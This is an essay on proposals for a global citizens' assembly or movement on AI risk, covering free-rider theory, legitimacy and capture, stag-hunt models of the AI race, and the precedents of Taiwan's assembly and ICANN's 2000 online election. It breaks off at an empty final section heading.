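# A global citizens' body on AI risk: proposals, precedents, design and ways it could fail

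## What a global citizens' body on AI risk would be for

A global citizens' body on AI risk would be an organisation of ordinary people from many countries who find out what researchers know about the dangers of advanced AI, agree on a position, and act on it together through petitions, visits to legislators or strikes. One proposal, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), calls for a worldwide citizens' assembly independent of governments and AI companies. Other campaigners have started with a petition. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks EU institutions and member states to lead efforts towards a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems until the companies can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe.

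Campaigners mostly worry about four dangers. People may lose control of AI systems, which then act in ways that nobody intended and nobody can stop. Criminals or governments may misuse the systems for fraud, break-ins or worse. The few companies that build the systems, or the states that command them, may gather power that no one can check. Many people may also lose their jobs. Nobody has settled how large these dangers are, and people disagree even within the frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). Landemore and Tang describe researchers leaving these companies amid disputes over catastrophic and extinction-level risks. A citizens' body would need some way to work out which dangers to worry about, and how much, before advising anyone else.

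### Four jobs

The work divides into four jobs, and each already has bodies that specialise in it.

- Settling facts: scientific panels, which are standing groups of experts who assess published evidence for governments and make no policy, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the United Nations panel on AI.
- Speaking for the public: citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, picked by lottery to resemble a population, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. (Opinion polls do a cheaper version, before people have heard any evidence.)
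- Coordinating action: trade unions and member movements, which can get many people to do the same thing on the same day.
- Pressing legislators: lobbies and campaign groups such as ControlAI, whose *Sign our open statement* asks governments for binding rules against dangerous AI models.

No existing organisation seems to do all four. PauseAI probably comes closest. The charter it adopted in March (PauseAI, 2026) describes an international citizens' movement and a federation of self-governing local groups under common rules. PauseAI knows of no other organisation building such a movement across continents. It coordinates volunteers and lobbies. But people join because they already want a pause, so it can speak for its members and hardly for the public at large. It also depends on others for its facts. In the discussion under its post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*,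 an Australian volunteer told a technical researcher that the group's meetings with politicians could not work without research like his to cite. The Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that promotes community assemblies and worldwide deliberation, concentrates on the public's voice.

### The free-rider problem

Of the jobs a global citizens' body could do, coordinating action has the best-known theory of why it fails. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) disputes the assumption that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it. Economists would call a law that makes AI safer a public good, because once one person in the group has the benefit, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others. If workers went on strike to win such a law, those who kept working would benefit from it as much as those who lost a day's pay.

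Suppose that a million people would each gain €1,000 from such a law, that a day's strike costs each striker €100, and that every striker raises the chance of getting the law by one in a million. If all of them strike, they get the law for certain and each ends up €900 better off. Now take one worker's decision. By joining she raises her own expected gain by

€1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = €0.001,

a tenth of a cent, at a cost of €100. That comparison is the same whether the others strike or not. If she thinks only of herself she goes to work, everyone else does too, and there is no law. Her day on strike would have been worth €1,000 to the million people taken together, ten times what it cost her, but practically all of that would have gone to other people. This is the free-rider problem: each person gains from the common effort whether or not they contribute, so too few contribute. It gets worse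 with numbers. In a group of ten identical members each gets a tenth of the benefit of acting, as Olson (2008), in *collective action*, put it, and in a group of a million a millionth.

Olson allowed, in a footnote about utopian movements, that a minute share of an infinite benefit could outweigh the cost of acting. A large finite benefit may not be enough, even when survival is at stake. Someone who expects AI to kill her otherwise might value the benefit at €10 million instead of €1,000, but her share would be only €10, a tenth of the day's pay. Striking is worthwhile only if she also counts the benefit to the other 999,999 people. Olson denied that unselfishness would help, comparing the unselfish contributor to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail, whose effort has no perceptible effect. That seems too quick, because an effect too small for any one person to notice can still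 be large when added up over a million people. In the original example, with €1,000 each, it adds up to ten times the cost. Recruitment therefore depends a good deal on how big people believe the danger is and how much they care about strangers, so a campaign that wants recruits will always be tempted to exaggerate the danger.

Olson's remedies were small groups and selective incentives, his term for rewards that go only to people who contribute or penalties that fall only on those who don't. Unions made membership a condition of getting the job. American farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates farmers received from cooperatives, and medical associations offered journals, referrals and insurance. A worldwide citizens' body has almost nothing of this kind to offer. It can draw on people's desire for their friends' approval, but Olson thought this could motivate people only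 in groups small enough for members to know each other. A large organisation can use it if it is a federation of small groups, which is a better argument for local chapters than administrative convenience.

The other solution is to make the action easy. Olson observed that people ignore the effort involved when it falls below some threshold, which is why they will vote or sign a petition without working out whether it is worthwhile. ControlAI reports more than 200,000 signatures on its statement. But legislators can see how little effort a signature takes. PauseAI's organisers make this criticism of their own side, arguing that people who take a small action when a campaign occasionally prompts them do not show decision-makers much commitment.

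*Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) compares Olson's gloomy prediction with the results of two decades of experiments. Typically, each player gets some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. In Ostrom's example, when a player puts in 10 units, each of the ten players receives 5, so the group receives 50 and the contributor gets back half of what she put in. Selfish players would give nothing, but actual players give between 40 and 60 per cent of their money in a single game or in the first round of a longer one. Giving then declines, and when players know which round is the last, more than 70 per cent of them give nothing in it.

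Ostrom's explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if enough others do, and that some will also spend their own money to punish those who hold back. Talking face to face keeps contributions up through the final round, even though nothing enforces people's promises. Promises sent by computer work much less well, which is a problem for a movement that would mostly meet online. Conditional cooperators need assurance, meaning reason to believe that others will keep the agreement, and Landemore and Tang base their proposal on the same need among rival companies and governments.

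These experiments show that people are not the egoists the simple model assumes. They are weaker evidence about a strike by a million strangers, because Ostrom's player recovers half of her contribution, while the striker in the example above recovers one part in a hundred thousand. Ordinary politics is a better guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls mass voting one of the most notorious failures of rational choice theory, since millions turn out although no single vote is likely to matter. It also points to groups such as the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, hardly any of whose members can have had a personal stake in the death penalty. Large numbers of people do act for a cause, but they do so most readily when it requires little sacrifice, unlike a strike.

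### Legitimacy and capture

A global citizens' body needs legitimacy, the acceptance that it has a right to speak or decide, if people outside it are to listen. Political scientists usually divide legitimacy into three parts. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in 1999, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens taking part and rulers responding to them, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between the two. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, define it as the quality of that process, meaning whether the people in charge must answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see how they do it, and whether the process is inclusive and open. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* summarizes input as government by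 the people, output as government for the people, and throughput as government with the people.

Participation, results and process do not substitute for each other freely. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for thin participation, and that strong participation can make up for poor results. According to Schmidt and Wood, a good process makes up for neither, while a bad one can discredit both. An assembly with impeccable procedures would gain little legitimacy from them if few people had heard of it and no government heeded it. The theory also developed around the EU, which makes law. A citizens' body makes no law and can achieve things only through other people's decisions. In its early years, with no results to show, it would have to justify itself by who takes part and how it works.

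The body could also lose that case through capture, in which it comes to serve a funder, government, company or faction instead of the public it was set up for. A commenter under PauseAI's post, passing on a worry from a private group chat, gave the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator meant to protect the public from the railway companies, which may have ended up using it to suppress competition. In the AI version, campaigners build public support for a halt, and the companies set up a sham consortium for self-regulation and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research may go ahead. The panel then forbids everyone else's research and exempts its own members in the name of safety.

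Another commenter replied that even this would leave less of a race than no regulation. That may be true, but it would also entrench the companies the campaign set out to restrain. PauseAI answered that a campaign can be designed to prevent a takeover, with a demand precise enough to make tampering obvious, power shared between the centre and the chapters, and a refusal to side with any party. No serious takeover attempt has yet tested these safeguards. Pressure can also come from a campaign's own members. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI, and the organisers work to keep the message from drifting towards those concerns.

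### Why the jobs pull against each other

A scientific panel can be useful to governments that disagree with each other, because it leaves policy to them. If one organisation publishes an estimate of the danger in spring and calls a strike over it in summer, its opponents will argue that it had already decided to strike and made the estimate to justify it. Even if they are wrong, the organisation has donors who gave money to win a campaign and members who joined because they were alarmed, and a finding that the danger is smaller than feared would disappoint both. How much campaigning reduces trust in an organisation's research is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how open the research is to outside checking.

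One organisation's reputation can affect another's even when they are legally separate, which weakens the obvious solution of splitting the jobs between them. PauseAI and PauseAI US have different leaders and approaches, and PauseAI says so at the top of its post. One commenter still argued that whatever either group does well reflects on the other, and that only a change of name would alter this. Another refused to give money to either while they shared a name, because of public attacks by the head of PauseAI US. A research arm named after its parent campaign could face the same problem.

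Popular demands about AI can also go out of date quickly. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, points out that a movement built a few years ago around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing used in training, would have an unworkable demand today. He argues that small groups of specialists can revise their demands faster than popular movements can. This is a strong objection to campaigning for specific technical thresholds. It has less force against a demand such as WeMove Europe's, that companies prove safety before they build or release their most powerful systems, because this leaves the thresholds to whoever does the testing. The question of who should do the testing remains open.

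A citizens' assembly may also disagree with the campaign that organised it. Its members, picked by lottery, may hear the evidence and decide against a pause. The organisers would then have to either tell their most committed activists to stop or ignore the result, which would mean the assembly was only for show. Even people who worry about AI have no common position. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion between Hollywood writers on strike over AI clauses, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about superhuman machines, whereas the climate movement's many factions at least agree on slowing global warming.

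There is a case that the jobs also help each other. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that fear organises people badly, and that what moves them is a positive story they had a hand in writing. On that view deliberation comes first and supplies the motive for action. It is a plausible guess, and it runs against the arithmetic of the strike, where a greater danger brings out more people. Past organisations have combined the jobs in different ways, and five questions bring out the differences:

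- Who belongs? Volunteers who share a cause, paying members and people picked by lottery have very different claims to speak for anyone else.
- Who settles the facts? It may be staff, outside scientists or a vote of the members, and the choice decides whether an unwelcome finding can get through.
- Who pays? A funder who can withdraw the money can bend a body's conclusions without ever giving an order.
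- What leverage does it have? Leverage is what a group can withhold or impose that its opponent cannot easily do without or ignore, such as labour, votes or a good name.
- What did it change? Laws, treaties and company decisions count for more here than signatures or headlines, and some of them would have happened anyway.

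## Proposals for a global citizens' assembly on AI

Since at least 2023, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, have wanted citizens picked by lottery to help govern AI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) placed the idea in a tradition that includes Swiss open-air assemblies, New England town meetings, Indian village assemblies and Brazilian participatory budgeting. These are good evidence that ordinary people can run a village or a city budget, but because they are all local and people mostly choose to attend, they are weak evidence about strangers picked by lot from every continent. The 2026 proposal has the narrower aim of slowing the race to build the most capable AI, and its argument comes from game theory.

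### Two races and a stag hunt

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to his company's systems. Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Landemore and Tang argue that the companies' race will continue even if the chief executives agree, because it is part of a larger race between the United States and China. Each government fears that holding back would give the other a strategic advantage. American companies and officials argue against binding rules mainly by saying that China would win, so an end to the race between states would also remove the companies' best excuse for opposing those rules.

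People often describe such races as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them all for days, only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. All the hunters would rather have the stag, but they settle for hares when they stop trusting each other to stay. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country can take by racing on.

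The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to punish defectors, which between states would take something like a world regulator. In a stag hunt it is enough that the players have assurance about each other. To see how much assurance, suppose that joint restraint is worth 4 to each player, that racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and that restraint is worth 0 if anyone else races. Let p be the probability a player gives to all the others holding back. Then restraint pays 4p on average and racing pays 3, so restraint is the better choice only if

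p > 3/4 = 0.75.

With a single rival, 75 per cent trust will do. With four rivals who each have a 90 per cent chance of holding back, independently of one another, the probability that all of them do is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

and restraint pays only about 2.6. The player races, although it trusts every one of its rivals and would rather have the slowdown. Each of the four would have to be about 93 per cent reliable to change its mind, and with ten rivals the figure is 97 per cent. The rivals are also doing the same sum. Once they see that racing pays, none of them is 90 per cent reliable any longer.

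Near the threshold, modest improvements in reliability can decide whether the slowdown holds. If inspections raise each rival's reliability from 90 to 95 per cent, p rises to 0.81, restraint yields about 3.3, and the slowdown holds. The result also depends on the assumption that the rivals act independently. If the four would abandon the slowdown only together, in response to the same bad news, p could be as high as 0.9.

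Landemore and Tang conclude that assurance requires both verification and a witness whom all parties believe. They think verification is coming, because the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could report whether a company is keeping to its pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to feel reassured, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang propose their citizens' assembly as the witness because it would represent humanity's diversity.

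Pledges are surely not enough. Even a company that intends to keep racing benefits if its rivals stop, so it has a reason to promise restraint. The agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk is therefore weak evidence of what any of them will do. Letting inspectors in is better evidence, because a company that planned to cheat would have a lot to lose from inspections.

### Players who prefer to win

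The argument assumes that no player would rather race when the others hold back. Suppose instead that racing while the others hold back is worth 5, because the winner takes most of the gains. Now racing beats restraint whether the others hold back (5 against 4) or not (3 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance cannot help, since a player with these payoffs races even if it is certain that its rivals will stop. One such player is enough to prevent the slowdown, and the others need not be sure that it exists. If a player sees more than one chance in four that some rival will race regardless, its p cannot reach 0.75, however trustworthy the rest are.

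Donald Trump talks like a player of this kind. In September he rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A leader who raced only out of fear of China might say much the same, so the remark does not settle which game he is playing. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That may be right about the two countries' interests, but the race may still continue because governments act on what they think they would gain.

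That in turn depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 4, and that winning the race is worth 6 if the technology stays under control and nothing if it doesn't. A government that puts the chance of disaster at one half values racing alone at 3, so it prefers joint restraint. A government that puts the chance at 10 per cent values racing alone at 5.4, so it prefers to race. The two options are equal when the chance is one third, since 6 × (1 − 1/3) = 4. With the same rivals and the same technology, a government is in a stag hunt if its estimate is above one third and in a prisoner's dilemma if it is below. Much of the disagreement between Washington and the people calling for a slowdown is probably about the danger rather than trust, and a witness to China's good behaviour would not resolve it. A shared assessment of the risk might, so whoever establishes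 the facts matters more than the stag hunt suggests.

Tang's favourite precedent, the Montreal Protocol, used more than assurance. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) warned that under voluntary commitments, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead, and pointed to the Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to Tang, managers switched refrigerants only once the treaty had set an end date and investors forced them to. The treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out cost money. In the example above, a penalty of 2 for racing alone cuts the payoff from 5 to 3 and turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Some coercion seems likely to be needed first to make assurance worth having, although Landemore and Tang write that the way out is assurance and not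 coercion.

Within one country, an ordinary law can impose the penalty, so the race among American companies is a much easier problem than the race among states. An assembly would therefore add most between states, where nobody can pass such a law. Unfortunately, a witness whom all sides believe is also hardest to find there. If seats followed population, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from China and 4 from the United States. American officials would ask whether the Chinese members could speak freely, and Chinese officials would ask who had run the lottery.

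### Landemore's three tiers

In August, a month before the joint proposal, Noema published Landemore's plan for a worldwide process. She would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global citizens' assembly and ideally combined with local referendums. She doubts there is time for this, so her plan begins with a quick stage and adds slower ones.

1. AI models run a global consultation. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta already reach around a billion people each, and their chatbots would ask users what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would turn the answers into an interim draft within months. They could also report by region, so that a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution, say, does not blur into the emphasis on development and data sovereignty that is more common in Africa and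 India.
2. People deliberate online, in real time and with each other, while AI systems act as facilitators. They test the first draft, correct its reasoning and replace parts of it.
3. Every country and region holds local and national assemblies, in person and online, with referendums where possible. Their results go to a global citizens' assembly, which can ratify, amend or supersede the earlier texts.

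Each stage produces a "constitution" for AI, a statement of principles that most people in the world could accept. Starting with the fastest stage makes sense when it is unclear how much time there is, because its draft will exist even if the slower stages never happen.

The draft would be a poor one if it were never improved. Landemore concedes that a text based on answers from a huge but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, and that the models summarising the answers have values of their own. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, a follow-up to her plan, adds that language models alone cannot represent humanity's interests because their training data is limited. She argues in the draft's defence that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. But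 states could enforce those constitutions in the meantime, and the correction often took more than a century. Her plan exists because time is short, so it cannot count on having that long to correct the draft, or on a state to enforce it until then.

The same difficulty affects what the constitution would do. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite, and which has gained influence over decades. She also proposes stronger penalties for those who refuse to take part, such as exclusion from joint safety research and from preferential arrangements for chips and computing power. Governments would have to impose these. The United States already restricts who may buy advanced chips, so a threat to leave it out of a chip-sharing arrangement would put little pressure on it. European governments are more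 exposed, as Landemore says, and a coalition of worried middle-sized countries might well form around a text like this. The coalition would have some influence over companies that want to sell in its members' markets, but it would not stop either of the two governments that matter most in the stag hunt.

The August plan is also in tension with the September one, which calls for an assembly independent of companies and governments. The August process starts on the companies' own platforms and relies on their chief executives for substantial resources. It then seeks official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results from governments. The United Nations would convene the final assembly, partly to keep technology companies from owning a process they began. Landemore justifies these choices mainly on grounds of speed and reach. But an expensive assembly that is meant to have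 consequences needs funders, and it needs institutions that will consider its recommendations. It can reduce its dependence by having many funders and relying heavily on none of them, but it can probably be completely independent only if nobody is obliged to consider what it recommends.

### Attaching deliberation to existing institutions

A more modest approach starts from institutions in which governments already take part. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, put forward five models of public participation in AI governance in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024). These include a "deliberative review", in which regional panels of citizens meet before a summit or a scientific report and public delegates carry their views into it. A "global assembly" has an independent core of members from many countries, picked by lottery, surrounded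 by community assemblies that people organise for themselves. It aims to produce consensus reports and a "cultural wave" that changes how people talk about AI. "Distributed dialogue" uses a network of conversations instead of a central assembly.

A deliberative review is cheap and has a guaranteed audience, but the hosts choose the subject. If a summit is about investment, its agenda has no place for a panel's conclusions about pausing AI development. An independent assembly can choose its own question but then has to persuade someone to consider its conclusions.

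The Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition for which Connected by Data acts as interim secretariat, published a white paper in July 2026 that looks for "docking points", places in United Nations and summit processes where the results of public deliberation could be fed in. The coalition, whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, followed it at the end of July with practical recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. By September it was designing community assemblies with the people who might run them. Docking points would give citizens a regular hearing, which the other plans can't guarantee, and organisers wouldn't have to build a new institution. But they would give citizens no leverage, because a government could ignore any recommendation it disliked.

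The community assemblies may be the more useful half. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) describe a global assembly as an institution that "activates and educates millions of people" and say that organisers were already setting one up, with climate as its first subject. One Project also plans a Global AI Assembly. Thousands of local meetings could activate millions of people, which a few hundred members cannot do by themselves. The meetings would also be small enough for people to notice who turns up, which Olson considered necessary for social approval to work as an incentive.

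### An assembly on AI in Taiwan

The most instructive example so far comes from Taiwan, where scammers were using generative AI to make fraudulent advertisements and the government was unwilling to censor them. In 2024, as Tang tells it, the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what people should do together about the problem. From those who replied with ideas, they chose 447 people to match the wider population. The members deliberated at tables of ten, with AI systems only facilitating, and an idea went forward only if its supporters convinced everyone else at the table. That July Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for online advertising platforms, though a government already worried about fraud might have proposed one without the assembly.

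Several things made this easier than a global assembly on frontier AI. The members shared a country and a language, the harm was familiar, and the body that asked the question could also propose a law. The rule about convincing the whole table suits a topic like fraud, which hardly anyone supports. On whether to halt frontier development, the same rule might allow only the mildest positions, because one determined opponent at each table can block anything stronger. A global assembly would probably have to settle for large majorities and publish the dissent.

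The size of Taiwan's assembly matters too. A group of 40 may be good at producing ideas, but it is a less reliable measure of what the public wants. If a population were split evenly on a question, a random sample of 40 would still divide 24 to 16 or more unevenly, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. With 447 people, a majority that lopsided would almost never happen by chance. Matching members by age, sex and region reduces the error somewhat, but it doesn't correct for other differences between people who agree to give up their weekends to discuss AI and those who don't. A larger survey alongside the assembly helps to show how far the members differ from everybody else, at least before they have heard the evidence.

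### Which questions an assembly can answer

Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, each worded differently, and found that between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals, and don't show what sort of regulation they want or from whom. A slowdown has drawbacks, such as later medicines or a smaller lead over China, which people cannot easily work through in a telephone poll but can discuss for several days in an assembly.

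*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are suited to questions about norms. They can also set limits before an emergency, so that officials who have to act fast know how far they may go and citizens know that officials will not exceed those limits. For example, an assembly might decide that a regulator may shut down a data centre for two weeks but needs parliament's consent to keep it shut for longer. After the emergency, an assembly can review whether officials acted legitimately. It should not diagnose technical problems or direct the response during the emergency, because its members lack the expertise and the time. Some of the evidence, such as the details of how a model helped someone design a weapon, is also too dangerous to show to a large group.

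This division weakens the case for using the assembly as a witness. Lay members cannot answer the technical question of whether a company has secretly trained a more powerful model. If evaluators tell the assembly that everyone is keeping to the agreement, a suspicious government will want to inspect the evaluators' work, and the assembly's endorsement adds little. The proposal makes more sense if the assembly has the other tasks. It could decide what counts as breaking the agreement, replacing the thresholds that companies now write for themselves, and later check whether the evaluators had been free to do their work. Arms inspection is similarly divided between a body that sets the limits and one that measures compliance.

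Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a national council designed to ease the limits of expertise and time. Its 100 representative members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool drawn largely from the companies, and would not draft any themselves. Choosing between finished texts is much easier than writing one, and three months is far longer than most assemblies spend on learning. But experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, which a federal agency would vet, so companies could influence the outcome through both the materials and the options.

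*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* responds to the complaint that assemblies are too slow. It argues that citizens' panels can reconvene quickly, and suggests several juries working in parallel on advanced AI. Members who have already studied the subject could probably meet again online within days of a new incident, soon enough to advise a government on what to do next, if not to handle the incident itself. Parallel juries have another advantage, because if organisers gave three juries different expert witnesses and all three reached the same conclusion, it would be hard to argue that the choice of witnesses had determined the result.

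### Assemblies that nobody has to heed

Governments have a mixed record of following the recommendations of national assemblies, even ones they set up themselves, and no government has agreed in advance to follow a global one. Landemore replies that a norm gives a coalition something to coordinate around. This can happen, but only if people outside the assembly keep quoting the result to politicians for years, because an assembly picked by lottery disbands when its work is done.

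This is close to the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, which names Landemore among the scholars whose work has made lotteries and deliberation prominent in research on AI and democracy. The essay argues for focusing instead on enduring democratic publics and how they shape what people do together. A party or a trade union outlasts any single decision, so it can punish those who break promises at the next election or round of bargaining, which a temporary group of strangers cannot do. An assembly could gain some of that power if lasting organisations promised beforehand to campaign for whatever it recommended, and kept that promise even if the assembly's members voted against a pause.

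Others would hold assemblies locally. A city council can change how it uses AI within months, and the residents who advised it can see whether it did. A reader of DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, a newsletter from an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, recommended the example of Amsterdam, which drew up its vision of AI with its citizens. Local assemblies are a better use of money for decisions about welfare software or street cameras. They cannot settle the race between companies and states, because no city decides how fast anyone trains the next model. But cities do decide whether to grant permits for data centres, so a local assembly on that question has more immediate leverage than any of the global plans has had so far.

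## Two attempts to represent the world's public: the ICANN election of 2000 and the Global Assembly

The global plans have two precedents. In 2000 the organisation that manages internet names let anyone with an email address and a postal address help elect its board. In 2021 a group of civil-society organisations drew 100 people by lottery from around the world to deliberate about climate change, and a successor did the same with 105 people in 2026.

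### An election open to anyone online

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, so that the same web address leads to the same site everywhere. The United States government began handing it this work in 1998. Creating a new ending like .com also affects trademarks and competition, as the NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001) points out. ICANN's original plan therefore gave ordinary users nine of the 19 seats on the board. In March 2000, after campaigners attacked a scheme for indirect elections, the board agreed to let users elect five directors straight away, one for each region of the world.

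The Carter Center, an American organisation that usually observes national elections, described the procedure in its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*. People registered for free by filling in an online form, waited for a letter containing a code, returned to the website to activate their membership, and voted online in the first ten days of October. ICANN expected at most about 20,000 people to register, and almost eight times as many did. *ICANN At Large* (Burns, 2000) reports ICANN's count of registrations by region, and ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) gives the number of people who activated their membership.

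| Region | Registered | Activated | Voted | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 315 | 130 | Nii Quaynor, Ghana |
| Asia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,246 | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh, Japan |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,442 | 11,309 | Andy Müller-Maguhn, Germany |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,548 | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos, Brazil |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,632 | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach, United States |
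| Total | 158,593 | 76,183 | 34,035 | |

Nearly four in five of the people who registered never voted. Some lost interest, and others never got their letter, since the post office returned about 10,000 letters to ICANN. Quaynor won Africa's seat with 67 votes. Each region elected one director regardless of turnout, so a vote in Africa counted about 136 times as much as a vote in Asia. The committee that designed the election accepted this imbalance because poorer regions would otherwise probably have had nobody on the board. It expected a worldwide vote for the other four seats to restore the balance, but ICANN never held that vote.

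### A contest between countries

In May 2000 ICANN published the number of registrations so far from each country. The United States had 6,915 and Germany, where the magazine Der Spiegel was running a registration drive, had 4,107. Japan had 338. Japanese internet companies and officials already feared losing the board's only Japanese member, and they set up a forum to recruit voters with the support of the telecommunications ministry. According to the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, many of the forum's member companies emailed their employees asking them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. A banner on Yahoo! Japan's front page probably brought in even more people.

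By 19 July Japan had 20,261 registered members and China had 71. A week later China had 28,732. The Chinese campaign apparently included a prize draw for a computer, open to anyone who had registered. The rush to register nearly crashed ICANN's servers, and an unknown number of people elsewhere gave up trying. India, with a billion people, ended up with 2,025 members.

Most of the Chinese recruits then dropped out. The two candidates from mainland China together won 2,499 votes, while Katoh, a Fujitsu employee backed by the Japanese government and several large companies, won 13,913, or 78 per cent of the vote. The Japanese recruitment drive also kept rivals off the ballot, because candidates whom ICANN had not nominated needed endorsements from 2 per cent of the region's active members, and the drive had raised that number. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan collected 765 endorsements, three fewer than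 the 768 ICANN required, although 2 per cent of the region's 38,246 active members is 764.92.

Japanese civil-society groups called the campaign undemocratic. The forum's members replied, correctly, that the rules did not forbid it. Until recently, Japanese employers and unions had also routinely told people how to vote in national elections. Even if the campaign was capture, checking identities would not have prevented it.

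Under the same rules, voters in North America and Europe elected critics of ICANN. *ICANN Names Names* reported that Auerbach, a researcher at Cisco, had accused ICANN's managers of colluding with special interests. Müller-Maguhn belonged to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The election therefore gave one seat to the candidate of a government and its leading companies, and two to people ICANN's managers would have been unlikely to pick.

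### Why ICANN held no second election

ICANN initially announced on its website that it had achieved its goal of "a large, globally diverse membership". The Carter Center's observer judged the election valid but the registration "seriously flawed". Nobody could properly check the voter list, and a person with several email addresses could easily have registered several times. The observer attributed the lack of known large-scale fraud partly to good faith and low stakes, neither of which the organizers of a vote on AI could count on.

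The NGO and Academic ICANN Study was more favorable. It found that people in every region had widely accepted the election as legitimate, and it recommended that members elect as many directors as the technical and business groups did. The two assessments were less independent than they look. The Markle Foundation, an American charity, paid for both and for part of the election, and the Carter Center's observer had sat on the committee that wrote the rules. But both list the election's faults in such detail that they are hard to read as advertising.

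ICANN's own study committee wanted to narrow the electorate. Its draft report would have given representation only to owners of domain names, according to *ICANN Stifling Public’s Voice?* (Wagner, 2001). Critics feared what Caslon Analytics called a "company union", a representative body that management controls. In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued that a worldwide election was unworkable and that governments could represent the public better. The board declined to hold another election, and in October it adopted new bylaws that ended direct election. Users instead got an advisory committee, which could send delegates to the committee that now chose about half the directors. The advisory committee had no vote on the board until 2010, when it gained the right to fill one seat.

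Lynn had a point, since a few tens of thousands of voters could not speak for hundreds of millions of internet users, and the Japanese campaign had shown how easily an organised group could win a region's seat. But most of the faults had remedies. ICANN could have hired a contractor to run registration, written rules for campaigns, or limited the weight of any one country. The people who decided against trying these also had to serve on the board with Auerbach and Müller-Maguhn, which probably influenced their decision.

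The elected directors disagreed among themselves. Quaynor served on the board committee that drafted the reform. Auerbach sued ICANN in 2002 because its managers had put conditions on his access to corporate records, and he won. The open comment forums that remained were evidently a poor replacement for elected critics. *Public Participation in ICANN*, a later Harvard study, found that users had posted many messages on the forums but very few substantive comments on some key decisions. The board had passed 597 of its 723 resolutions without a dissenting vote, and only ten of the 42 directors in its history had ever voted no.

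### Drawing lots for the whole world

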